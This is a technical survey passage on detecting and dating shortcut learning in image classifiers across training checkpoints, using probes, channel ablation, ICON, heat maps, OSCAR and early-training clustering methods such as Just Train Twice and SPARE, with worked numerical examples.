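The main objection to all these methods is that a channel may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Bau and colleagues found one channel in a GoogLeNet that responded to horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets.

This can make a small change look large. Suppose a channel's activation for school buses is 5.0 at both epoch 10 and epoch 100, while its activation for sunflowers rises from 4.9 to 5.1. Its strongest patches change from all buses to all sunflowers, and its position in ConceptEvo moves accordingly, although its responses have hardly changed. The channels that went from roads to cars and aeroplanes may also have changed very little, because Network Dissection keeps only the best name. A single name can also hide a problem if the channel's second meaning is a spurious feature.

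One reply is that individual channels are still far more meaningful than chance would predict. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures that preserved all the information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels did. After they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the mixtures and 51.9% with the original channels, so the two were about equally useful for the task. The experiment supports examining single channels, but does not show that each has only one meaning. It also counts against relying on patches, because the strongest patches for one mixture made it look like a consistent head detector, although its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single channel.

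Other methods try to represent the several meanings a channel can have. ConceptEvo places a polysemantic channel between its concepts. This works only if both concepts appear among the channel's top ten images, and a third concept may lie at the same point. *CAN* counts every concept whose match with a channel exceeds a threshold, so it could list both buses and sunflowers at both epochs. Its hierarchy also helps with cases like horses and dogs, which are separate concepts at one level but fall under mammals at a higher one. I2X partly avoids the problem by clustering the activations of all channels together, and RSVC, described earlier, also looks for patterns across channels.

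A developer who already suspects a particular cue does not need to name the channels. From the four pictures of petals and cars, the developer can calculate two numbers for any channel: the average response to yellow minus the average response to blue, and the average response to petals minus the average response to cars. In the first table, these are 8 and 1 for the first channel, 0.5 and 7.5 for the second, and 4.5 and 4.5 for the third. With a hundred flowers and a hundred cars, each in both colours, the developer could plot both numbers at every checkpoint and see when the channel became sensitive to colour. School buses would not affect the result, because every checkpoint is tested on the same pictures.

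## Telling a cue the network uses from one it only represents

The fourth premise of the argument for comparing checkpoints is that what a network detects drives its prediction. To test this, a developer has to change the image or the network and see whether the prediction changes.

### Three meanings of "learned"

"The network has learned the shortcut" can mean that the network encodes the cue, that the cue influences its predictions, or that the cue dominates them, and each of these claims needs a separate test.

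- A network encodes a cue if someone can tell from the activations whether the cue is present. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the cue (yellow or blue, say) from one layer's activations and then has to do so for new images.
- A cue influences predictions if changing the cue alone changes some of them. The test is to recolour a picture, run both versions through the checkpoint and compare the answers.
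- A cue dominates if the network usually chooses the cue's label when the core feature points to another. The test is a conflict set.

Suppose a network adds up evidence from shape and colour and answers "round petals" if the total is positive. Shape contributes 3 for round petals and −3 for other petals when they are in focus, but only 0.5 or −0.5 when they are blurred. Yellow contributes c and blue contributes −c. If c is 0, colour has no influence, even if a channel encodes it perfectly. If c is 1, recolouring changes the answer only for blurred flowers. If c is 4, colour determines the answer for every flower.

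A network must encode any cue that influences its predictions, though perhaps in a form that a linear probe cannot read. But it can encode a cue that has no influence on its predictions, or one that influences them without dominating, so a successful probe is weak evidence of a shortcut.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained ResNet50s to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities. In one training set, all but 50 of 10,000 images showed either a blond woman or a non-blond man. The other was roughly balanced. A probe on the last hidden layer predicted gender with an AUC of 0.982 in the biased network and 0.972 in the balanced one, although the biased network did far worse on the rare combinations. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have encoded gender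 before this training. The probe results differed more with InceptionV3 on chest X-rays, where the AUC for the patient's sex was 0.877 in the biased network and 0.758 in the balanced one.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure a cue's influence with a "spurious score" in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They start with images that lack the cue and that the network does not assign to the cue's class. They then add the cue and measure the share of images that the network now assigns to that class. The original object stays in the picture, so a high score also indicates that the cue dominates the object. They treat a network as reliant on the cue if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its scores for all their cues and classes are below 0.1.

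### Dating the shortcut in one run

In this invented example, a network learns to tell round petals from pointed ones. Most of the round-petalled flowers in the training set are yellow, and most of the pointed ones are blue. The developer has 200 test photographs of flowers in their usual colours and makes a conflict set by swapping yellow and blue in each. A probe predicts the colour from the last hidden layer.

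| Epoch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy for colour | 91% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Accuracy, usual colours | 50% | 58% | 84% | 95% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy, swapped colours | 50% | 53% | 52% | 31% | 18% | 36% | 61% | 74% |

The two rows of accuracy figures also measure influence. At epoch 5, the network is right about 95% of the flowers in their usual colours and 31% after the swap, so the swap must have changed at least 64% of its answers. If the developer requires 90% accuracy from the probe, a gap of 10 points as a sign of influence, and accuracy below 50% on the conflict set as a sign of dominance, the tests give these dates:

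| | First checkpoint | Still true at epoch 100? |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes colour | 0 | Yes |
| Colour influences predictions | 2 | Yes |
| Colour dominates predictions | 5 | No |

The probe can read colour even from random filters, so its accuracy means little unless compared with its accuracy on the untrained weights. By epoch 100, the network relies mostly on shape, but the swap still changes at least 24% of its answers, so one could defend either a yes or a no to whether the finished network "has the shortcut".

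The thresholds are arbitrary, and small test sets make the dates even less certain. With 200 pictures, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy at epoch 2, measured as 52%, could be above or below the threshold. With more than two classes, the developer should count how often the network chooses the cue's class, because an error on a conflict image may have nothing to do with the cue.

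### Finding the changeover by halving the interval

In this run, colour dominates at epoch 10 but not at epoch 100. If the developer saved every epoch and colour stopped dominating only once, a binary search can find the change without testing all 89 checkpoints in between. The developer tests the middle checkpoint, keeps the half of the interval that contains the change, and repeats. Suppose epoch 37 is the first at which colour no longer dominates.

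| Epoch tested | 55 | 32 | 43 | 37 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does colour dominate? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remaining interval | 10–55 | 32–55 | 32–43 | 32–37 | 34–37 | 35–37 | 36–37 |

Seven tests are enough for 90 epochs because seven halvings can narrow an interval of up to 2⁷ = 128 epochs to one. Starting from epochs 20 and 50, which the first table already covers, would take only five tests.

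The method fails if reliance rises and falls. A developer who started from epochs 0 and 100 would find that colour dominates at neither and would have no reason to look further, although it dominated for about 30 epochs in between. Halving can also find one changeover and miss others. If colour dominated until epoch 25 and again from epoch 61 to epoch 80, a developer who tested epoch 55 would then search the earlier half and miss the second period. It is safer to test a coarse series of checkpoints first and halve every interval in which the result changes, though even this can miss a short change between two checkpoints.

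Running 400 pictures through 89 checkpoints of a small network may take only minutes, so the developer may as well test them all. Halving is more useful when each test is slow, for example when it involves removing every channel in turn. Accuracy on the swapped flowers climbs gradually from 36% to 61% between epochs 20 and 50, so the epoch that halving finds, 37, may not mark any particular change in the network.

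### Removing a channel

The developer can remove parts of the network one at a time to find out which are responsible. Suppose one channel responds strongly to yellow at both epoch 10 and epoch 100. The developer replaces the channel's output with its average over all the test pictures, so that it no longer carries information about the flower, and measures accuracy again.

| | Epoch 10, intact | Epoch 10, channel removed | Epoch 100, intact | Epoch 100, channel removed |
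|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual colours | 97% | 82% | 98% | 97% |
| Swapped colours | 18% | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| Gap | 79 points | 14 points | 24 points | 20 points |

At epoch 10, most of colour's influence passes through this channel. At epoch 100, colour still has some influence, but removing the channel barely reduces it. The channel responds to yellow as strongly as before, so a method that labels channels or compares the patches that activate them most strongly would show no change.

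The replacement value matters. Suppose the network's score for "round" is

score = shape + 3 × channel − 1.5

where shape is 1 for round petals and −1 for pointed ones, and the channel is 1 for yellow and 0 for blue. The intact network gets both conflict pictures wrong, with scores of 0.5 for the yellow pointed flower and −0.5 for the blue round one. Setting the channel to zero makes every flower look blue to the next layer. The scores become −2.5 and −0.5, so the network calls both flowers pointed and accuracy is 50%. Setting it to its average of 0.5 gives −1 and 1, which are both correct. A developer who used zero could wrongly conclude that the network had learned little about shape.

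When removing a direction changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. In their biased networks, Achara and colleagues removed the direction in the last hidden layer that corresponded to gender or sex, and classification performance did not change. The networks may have had other ways to get the same information, or the direction that best predicts an attribute may not be the one the classifier uses.

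### Scoring neurons by the regions they respond to

Removing every channel in turn is slow, and a cue spread over several channels may survive each removal. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, propose a score for picking out candidates to remove together. It requires images in which somebody has marked the pixels of the spurious feature. For each neuron in the last hidden layer (in a ResNet, the average of a whole channel), they make a Grad-CAM heat map and keep only its hottest area. The neuron spurious score is the share of this area that lies on the spurious feature, averaged over N images:

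s = (1/N) Σ (hot area on the spurious feature ÷ total hot area)

If 15 of the 20 image squares in a neuron's hot area are on the spurious feature, the image contributes 0.75. Le and colleagues used 50 training images.

Le and colleagues tested the score on photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive. Colour calibration patches appear in 47% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones, so a network can learn that a patch means "benign". A ResNet18 correctly classified only 37% of the conflict set, which consists of malignant lesions with a patch inserted. They then cut the connections to the output from all neurons that scored above 0.7. They also refitted the last layer on group-balanced data, both with and without these neurons.

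| | Malignant, with patch | Malignant, no patch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 37% | 57% | 84% |
| High-scoring neurons removed | 40% | 59% | 85% |
| Last layer refitted | 51% | 75% | 84% |
| Neurons removed, last layer refitted | 56% | 77% | 85% |

Removing the neurons helped by only 3 points on its own and 5 points after refitting, while refitting alone gained 14 points. The high-scoring neurons were evidently only a minor cause of the network's errors.

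Mixed neurons are one explanation. Many neurons had scores between 0.2 and 0.7, and their heat maps fell on the patch in some images and on the lesion in others. Removing such a neuron also removes useful information, but keeping it leaves part of the shortcut in place. Le and colleagues had the same problem when they searched the whole network for connections that encode the patch. After they removed these connections, inserting a patch barely changed the predictions, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. The subnetworks for core and spurious features were therefore not fully separate here, although some earlier experiments had suggested that they were.

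How the last layer combines neurons may matter more than which neurons encode the cue. A more thorough method of refitting on balanced data raised accuracy on the conflict set from 37% to 71%. It set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, but the neurons' average spurious score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. A developer who tracked only this score would have missed most of the improvement.

The score also depends on the size of the spurious feature. If the background fills 70% of a bird photograph, a randomly placed heat map will score about 0.7, but for a small colour patch it will score close to zero. A fixed threshold such as 0.7 is much stricter for patches than for backgrounds. When comparing checkpoints, the developer should look for neurons whose score rises well above its value in the untrained network, then remove them to see whether this changes the network's predictions.

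### ICON and the problem with probes

A probe can seem to detect a cue that the network does not encode. Suppose half the images in a test set show melanoma, and a dark circle from the microscope appears in 90% of those and 10% of the others. A probe on a layer that encodes only the diagnosis could still predict the circle with 90% accuracy, because the circle and the diagnosis are correlated. In a test set where they are unrelated, the same probe would do no better than chance. Using such a test set is the best way to avoid this error, but with medical records it may be impossible to assemble one that removes the correlation between every pair of related attributes.

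Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, correct for these correlations statistically. The developer labels a few hundred images with every cue that might matter, along with the true class. For each layer, ICON finds the combination of these labels and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts both from the data and looks for the next pair, until a new pair would add less than 1%. It then divides the variance in each combination of activations among the labels. The label with the largest weight gets credit for everything it can explain, the next gets credit only for what remains, and so on. The shares add up to one:

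share of cue 1 + share of cue 2 + … + share of the true class + unexplained share = 1

In the microscope example, the circle and the diagnosis have a correlation of 0.8. The circle alone would explain 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in an activation that follows the diagnosis exactly. ICON starts with the diagnosis, which explains all of the variance, leaving none for the circle to explain.

Rane and colleagues compared ICON with a linear probe on VGG-16 networks that classify skin lesions into nine classes. They trained ten networks with increasing reliance on a microscope circle by inserting the circle into 0% to 90% of the melanoma training images. They then tested the clean network, which was trained without circles, on nine sets of images in which the correlation between circle and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the circle less than 1% of the importance in the last two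 layers on all nine sets. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12%, about twice an equal share among the 18 cues and classes.

ICON also responded when the shortcut was real, and its figure for the circle in the output rose from about 0% to 43% over the ten networks. A comparison by layer shows the difference between encoding and using a cue especially well. Both the clean network and one trained with circles on 40% of the melanoma images encoded the circle in their early layers. In the last five layers, the circle disappeared from the clean network but kept a large share in the network trained with circles. Linear probes showed slight and inconsistent differences between the two networks.

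A network trained on brain scans distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance, which supports ICON's result. They also compared training epochs of a network that estimates age from brain scans. ICON could explain only a small share of this network's output. The position of the scanner accounted for most of that share early in training, and age did later. A developer with a series of checkpoints would want this kind of comparison, but nobody had planted a shortcut here, so it is unknown when the network's reliance on each cue actually changed.

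ICON's rule for dividing shared variance can suppress a false alarm, but it can also hide a real shortcut. Suppose an activation is the sum of circle and diagnosis, with slightly more weight on the diagnosis. The diagnosis comes first and gets about 90% of the credit, leaving 10% for the circle, even though the two contribute almost equally. A small change in weights between two checkpoints could reverse these figures, making it look as if the network had switched cues.

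ICON has other limits, most of which Rane and colleagues acknowledge. It detects only linear relationships and can attribute variation only to the cues it is given. A large unexplained share, such as the 22% in the age network's output, may mean that a cue is missing but does not show which one. In hidden layers, ICON measures how much of the variation a cue accounts for, and a cue with a small share could still have a large effect on the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend checking ICON's results with targeted tests.

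### Heat maps when the cue is known

Heat maps seem more direct, and they do not require labels for every possible cue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook with working code, tests them on a planted shortcut. Birchfield explains in the preface that an AI model wrote the text, so it is worth running the code before relying on the figures.

The task was to tell cats from automobiles in small CIFAR-10 photographs. One network trained on ordinary images and another on images in which every automobile had a 5-pixel-wide white square in the top left corner.

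| | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, marked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Training with the marker | 63.0% | 98.0% |

The square must have appeared only on automobiles in the marked test images, because a network that relied on it could not have reached 98% if the cats had it too. This reliance lowered its accuracy on the clean images to 63%. If there were equal numbers of each class and the network got every cat right, it recognised only 26% of the unmarked automobiles.

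Birchfield then counted how often the hottest point of each Grad-CAM heat map and each saliency map fell inside the 5 × 5 corner, which covers about 2.4% of the image. A saliency map shows how strongly a slight change in each pixel would affect the class score.

| Network and test images | Saliency map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, marked images | 0% | 0% |
| Training with the marker, marked images | 96% | 100% |
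| Training with the marker, clean images | 56% | 92% |

Both methods found the marker when it was present and gave no false positives for the ordinary network. The last row is more surprising, since the corner of a clean image contains nothing unusual. The network may have learned to treat the missing square as evidence for a cat. Birchfield concludes that Grad-CAM is more trustworthy when the marker is absent. That is reasonable for this network, but one small experiment is not enough to show that it holds in general.

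The test is also about as easy as such a test can be, because the cue is small, bright and always in the same place, and the experimenter knew which corner to check. Someone who saw a hot spot on an empty corner without knowing about the marker might dismiss it as noise.

### Heat maps when the cue is unknown

Adebayo and colleagues studied that harder case. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. They then compared explanations from networks that relied on the cue with explanations from normal networks, asking whether:

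- explanations of images with the cue pointed to it, which matters when the developer already suspects the cue;
- explanations of images without the cue looked different in the two kinds of network, which could warn a developer who does not suspect anything;
- a normal network's explanations of images with the cue looked like those of a network that relied on it, which would be a false alarm.

A developer who knew what to look for could use heat maps to confirm that a network relied on a visible cue such as the tag, but heat maps were less effective for the blurred background. If the developer did not know the cue, none of the methods could conclusively detect that the network relied on it. Heat maps also produced false alarms by highlighting the cue in networks that did not use it.

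Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, roughly half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw explanations, while a control group saw only the predictions. No explanation method helped participants who had not been warned about possible spurious cues. Among those who had been warned, there was evidence of a benefit only for visible cues and from only one method, which measures how much predictions depend on a concept that the user supplies.

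This may not conflict with Grad-CAM's 92% on clean images, because Birchfield's test automatically checked a known corner, while Adebayo and colleagues compared the overall appearance of heat maps, which a change in one small corner may barely affect. Both results fit the view that heat maps are good for confirming a suspected cue but poor for finding an unsuspected one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may work even for unknown cues.

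### Comparing whole sets of heat maps

Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR to replace the inspection of individual heat maps with a statistical test. OSCAR compares the suspect network with two others: a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data, and a network trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as gender. For each network, it divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by average heat. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images to produce one ranking per network.

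Some regions, such as the centre of the face, may be important to all three networks. OSCAR therefore uses a linear regression on the reference network's ranking to predict the other two rankings, and keeps only the errors, e. The result is a partial correlation:

ρ = correlation(e of the suspected network, e of the attribute network)

A high correlation means that, compared with the reference network, the suspected network gives extra weight to the regions that are useful for recognising the attribute. The correlation was about 0.96 for the biased hair-colour ResNet50. When Achara and colleagues added more blond men and non-blond women to the training set, it fell and eventually became negative, while the probe's AUC for gender stayed between 0.97 and 0.99. On chest X-rays, the correlation fell towards zero.

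They also intervened on the regions by changing the weights of those associated with gender and those associated with the task, just before the network averages its last channels over the image. For ResNet50, accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they shuffled the regions, it averaged 21.1%. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation alone that the regions affected the predictions. On chest X-rays, however, the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet50 rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and that of an InceptionV3 fell slightly.

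OSCAR requires images that line up with one another, as cropped faces and X-rays roughly do, so it does not suit photographs of birds in different positions. It also requires a suspected attribute and enough balanced data to train the reference network.

A single ranking for the whole dataset can also hide shortcuts that affect only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the correlation for each image and groups images with similar patterns. It found several distinct patterns within the same dataset, with different error rates.

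To apply OSCAR to a series of checkpoints, a developer could train the reference and attribute networks once, then calculate ρ for each checkpoint and plot it beside the conflict accuracy. Achara and colleagues did not try this. Their networks with different shares of exceptions came from separate runs.

### When the explanation itself drifts

If a heat map changes between two checkpoints, the network may have begun to use a different cue, or the explanation method may simply be unstable. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, introduce a family of measures for this kind of instability. The one for checkpoints, ERI-M, is

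ERI-M = 1 / (1 + Δ)

where Δ is the distance between the explanations of the same image at two checkpoints. Identical explanations give a value of 1, and larger changes bring it closer to 0. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a method called Integrated Gradients, ERI-M was 0.9868, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.013.

A high value does not mean an explanation is correct. As Sengupta and colleagues point out, a method that produced the same heat map for every image and network would score a perfect 1. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the stable heat maps mainly highlighted edges, which they warn may not reflect meaningful features.

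When the aim is to find out when a network uses a shortcut, a low ERI-M does not necessarily mean the heat map is bad. ERI-M assumes that the network's behaviour has hardly changed between the checkpoints. If the network has switched from using the background to using the bird, a good heat map should change too. But a switch from the colour of a digit to its shape may leave the heat on the same strokes, so ERI-M can stay high even though the network now uses a different cue.

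The conflict set can help separate real changes in the heat maps from noise. In the invented run, the developer could first measure Δ between neighbouring late checkpoints whose predictions match on both versions of every flower. This estimates how much the heat maps vary when behaviour stays the same. If Δ between epochs 20 and 50 is no larger, the heat maps provide no evidence of the changeover, even if a few seem to show the heat moving from one part of the flower to another.

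## Finding the affected training images from an early checkpoint

Many of the tests described so far need a conflict set, and a developer can only build one for a cue they already suspect. They may be able to find conflict images for other cues from an early checkpoint's outputs. If the network has learned to recognise water but not yet birds, its outputs for waterbirds on land will differ from its outputs for waterbirds on water, even if the backgrounds are unlabelled. This method requires the network to learn the shortcut first, but it uses only the network's outputs, so it does not depend on what channels detect or whether they keep their roles.

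### Learning from early mistakes

Nam and colleagues noticed that in networks with a harmful spurious feature, the training loss on images that matched the feature soon fell to almost zero. On conflict images, it rose at first and began to fall only later.

Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. The first is meant to take the shortcut. Its loss function multiplies the usual gradient for each image by p^q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1, so it learns most from images it already finds easy. The second network gives each image the weight

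W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' losses on that image. A conflict image with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75. When 99.5% of the tinted training digits had their class colour, the method raised accuracy on the conflict set from 28.15% to 63.49%.

*Just Train Twice* uses a simpler procedure. It trains a network for a limited number of epochs and collects the training images that this network misclassifies, called the error set. It then trains a second network on data in which each of these images appears many times. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

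The error set is less useful as a list of exceptions to the shortcut. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. The published figures imply a set of about 257 images, more than half of them waterbirds on water, and only about 37% of the landbirds on water were in it. The early network often mistook waterbirds for landbirds even on their usual background, probably because waterbirds are only 23% of the training images. Including the waterbirds on water helped the second network, but they would mislead a developer trying to identify the shortcut.

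The method is also sensitive to how long the first network trains. On Waterbirds, it worked well with 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Choosing the settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5%. The method therefore needs some validation images with labeled backgrounds, although 119 were enough here.

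### Why the outputs separate

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proposed SPARE ("separate early and resample"). The method looks for groups in the network's outputs, whether or not the predictions are correct.

Their theorem builds on earlier work showing that a network behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. For a task with two classes, it splits the output for an image into a core part and a spurious part:

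core part ≈ s · a² · (images in the class) / n

spurious part ≈ s · b² · (images in the class with the cue − images in the other class with the cue) / n

Here n is the number of training images, a and b are the strengths of the core and spurious features in the input, and s is proportional to the number of updates. The formulas give the push towards the image's own class, so a negative spurious part pushes towards the other class.

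Suppose 95 of 100 waterbirds are on water and 5 are on land, and the reverse is true of 100 landbirds. If we leave out s and set a = 1, the core part is 100/200 = 0.5 for every waterbird. The background part is b² × (95 − 5)/200 = 0.45b² for waterbirds on water and −0.45b² for those on land.

| | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Output if b² = 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Output if b² = 2 | 1.40 | −0.40 |

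If b² = 2, the network mistakes the five exceptions for landbirds, so *Just Train Twice* would find them. If b² = 1, it classifies them correctly, so the error set would be empty even though their outputs are still far from those of the other 95.

The core part is the same for all waterbirds, so only the background and random variation between images affect the grouping. Yang and colleagues prove that the outputs of nearly all images separate if the spurious part is large enough compared with this variation. The proof makes several assumptions:

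- Each image is the sum of a core pattern, a spurious pattern and random noise, and the patterns do not overlap mathematically. All images in a class share the same core pattern.
- The network has two fully connected layers and random starting weights. It learns by gradient descent on the squared error.
- There are more training images, and more neurons, than input values.
- Training has only just begun.

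The Waterbirds experiment does not meet these conditions. It uses a pretrained ResNet50 and 4,795 training images, while a 224 × 224 colour image, the usual input for that network, has about 150,000 values. Yang and colleagues say similar results can be shown for convolutional networks, but their proof covers only the two-layer case.

A second theorem covers a slightly later stage, when the linear approximation has finished learning. Here, a feature is simple if R, the ratio of its variation to its strength, is small. For an image with the usual cue, the core feature contributes at most about √2 · R(spurious)/R(core) to the output, where the correct output is 1 or −1. If R is 0.1 for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature, this limit is about 0.14. If R is the same for both, the limit is about 1.41, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a shortcut.

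### From clusters to a new training sample

SPARE trains the network normally for a short time and records its outputs for all training images. It then applies k-means, which groups points around k centres, to each class separately. To choose k, it uses the silhouette score. For one image this is

(d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂)

where d₁ is the average distance to images in the same cluster and d₂ the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart.

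For the rest of training, SPARE draws each image with probability proportional to (1/cluster size)^λ. In the waterbird example, suppose k-means returns one cluster of 92 images, 91 on water and 1 on land, and another of 8 images, 4 on water and 4 on land.

| λ | Draws from the cluster of 92 | Draws from the cluster of 8 | Draws that show a waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92% | 8% | 5% |
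| 1 | 50% | 50% | 26% |
| 2 | 8% | 92% | 46% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | 50% |

With perfect clusters of 95 and 5, λ = 1 would be enough to balance the backgrounds. Here only half the images in the small cluster are exceptions, so balance requires a higher λ, but then the network sees the same eight photographs repeatedly. Yang and colleagues used λ = 1 for silhouette scores of at least 0.9 and λ = 2 or 3 for lower ones. They say this needs no further tuning but do not give a rule for choosing between 2 and 3.

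A developer could also cluster held-out images in this way and use the small clusters as a rough conflict set for later checkpoints. Held-out images are better than training images, which the network may have memorised by those checkpoints. Low accuracy on the set at the early checkpoint would prove little, because that checkpoint's outputs determined which images are in the set.

### Choosing the epoch

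Yang and colleagues considered only the first one or two epochs for their four benchmark datasets. They chose the epoch at which the clusters best recovered the known groups in the validation set, which was epoch 1 for CelebA and epoch 2 for the others. This method still requires group labels, but a wrong choice does less harm than it does with *Just Train Twice* because there are few candidates.

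The number of updates is probably a better guide than the number of epochs. With batches of 128, two epochs of Waterbirds are about 75 updates. The saving schedule suggested earlier includes a checkpoint close to that point.

Networks that start from random weights need longer. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet50 from scratch on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts ImageNet photographs of animals into nine broad classes and has no group labels. They inspected the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8, the insect images formed two visibly different clusters. The network correctly classified all 18,974 images in one cluster but only 36% of the 7,026 in the other. Heat maps suggested that it was using green leaves to recognise insects, and it often mistook frogs for insects. This result is the most relevant to diagnosis because nobody had planted the cue or told the researchers what to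 look for.

Weighting by inverse cluster size can favour the wrong images. The network classified all 1,578 frogs in one cluster correctly but only 11% of the 2,322 in the other, so this method would give more weight to the frogs that the network already recognised. A developer should therefore check each cluster's accuracy and look at its images before assuming that the smaller cluster contains the exceptions.

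### What the headline gains compare

Yang and colleagues report that SPARE improves worst-group accuracy by up to 21.1% over the best existing methods and is up to 12 times faster. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the four benchmarks. Their version of Colored MNIST has five classes of two digits each, and 99.5% of the training images have the colour assigned to their class. UrbanCars contains images of city and country cars with two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car, each matching the label 95% of the time. Group DRO trains the model using the true group of every training image.

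| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best rival without training group labels | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 77.4% (Correct-n-Contrast) | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 88.5% (Correct-n-Contrast) | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 88.8% (Correct-n-Contrast) | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% (*Just Train Twice*) | 76.9% | 75.2% |

The gain of 21.1 percentage points is SPARE's lead over *Just Train Twice* on UrbanCars. On the other three datasets, the next-best method was Correct-n-Contrast, also a two-stage method, which SPARE beat by 1.5 to 5.6 points. Yang and colleagues could not get Correct-n-Contrast to run on UrbanCars, so the largest gain comes from the only dataset without that comparison.

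The UrbanCars figures are also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues calculate worst-group accuracy by subtracting the largest drop from the accuracy on ordinary images. For *Just Train Twice*, this gives 95.9 − 40.1 = 55.8%, which matches the table. For SPARE, their reported drop of 8.9 points would give 96.6 − 8.9 = 87.7%, not the 76.9% in the table. SPARE scores higher either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

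The figure of 12 compares the computation needed for training, not measured times, and leaves out tuning. SPARE needs about as much computation as ordinary training, while Correct-n-Contrast needs 2 to 12 times as much, depending on the dataset. In a timed comparison on Waterbirds, SPARE took 1 hour 16 minutes, Correct-n-Contrast took 4 hours 25 minutes (about 3.5 times as long), and *Just Train Twice* took 9 hours 5 minutes (about 7 times as long).

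Worst-group accuracy also reflects how a method corrects training more than how well it finds the affected images. On Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* scored 83.1% in these experiments. Using SPARE's groups with its own way of repeating images raised this to 86.2%, and using SPARE's sampling as well raised it to 91.6%, so better groups account for only about 3 of the 8.5 points gained. The groups found on CelebA are more direct evidence of how well each method identifies the affected images. SPARE's groups mainly followed gender, the spurious feature, while those of *Just Train Twice* mainly followed hair colour, which is the label.

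On Restricted ImageNet, SPARE raised accuracy on frog images without their usual cue from 80.8% to 92.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test group of 26 images, in which case three more images were classified correctly.

### New proofs and a method without an early checkpoint

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a network learns a shortcut first, without treating the network as linear. In their artificial data, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and the spurious feature is a single input. A two-layer network learns the spurious feature exponentially fast. At the end of the period they analyse, it classifies almost all ordinary examples correctly and almost all exceptions incorrectly, so an error set would contain nearly all the exceptions and little else. But this result requires the share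 of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Their preliminary evidence suggests that if the share is fixed, the network eventually learns the core feature too.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that a simplified model learns a stronger and frequent spurious feature faster early in training. It argues that common measures of an image's difficulty are unsuitable for choosing training images in this situation because they do not separate the difficulty of the core feature from that of the spurious one. For example, a waterbird may be hard to classify because it is on land or because a branch hides its beak.

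*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses the finished network, so there is no need to choose an epoch. It blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted label changes. Blurring should change predictions that depend on memorised details of individual exceptions, but not those that follow a background rule. On Waterbirds, the method flagged about 70% of the images in each of the two exceptional groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Of the 462 flagged images, 169 were exceptions. Resampling based on these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when resampling with the true group labels.

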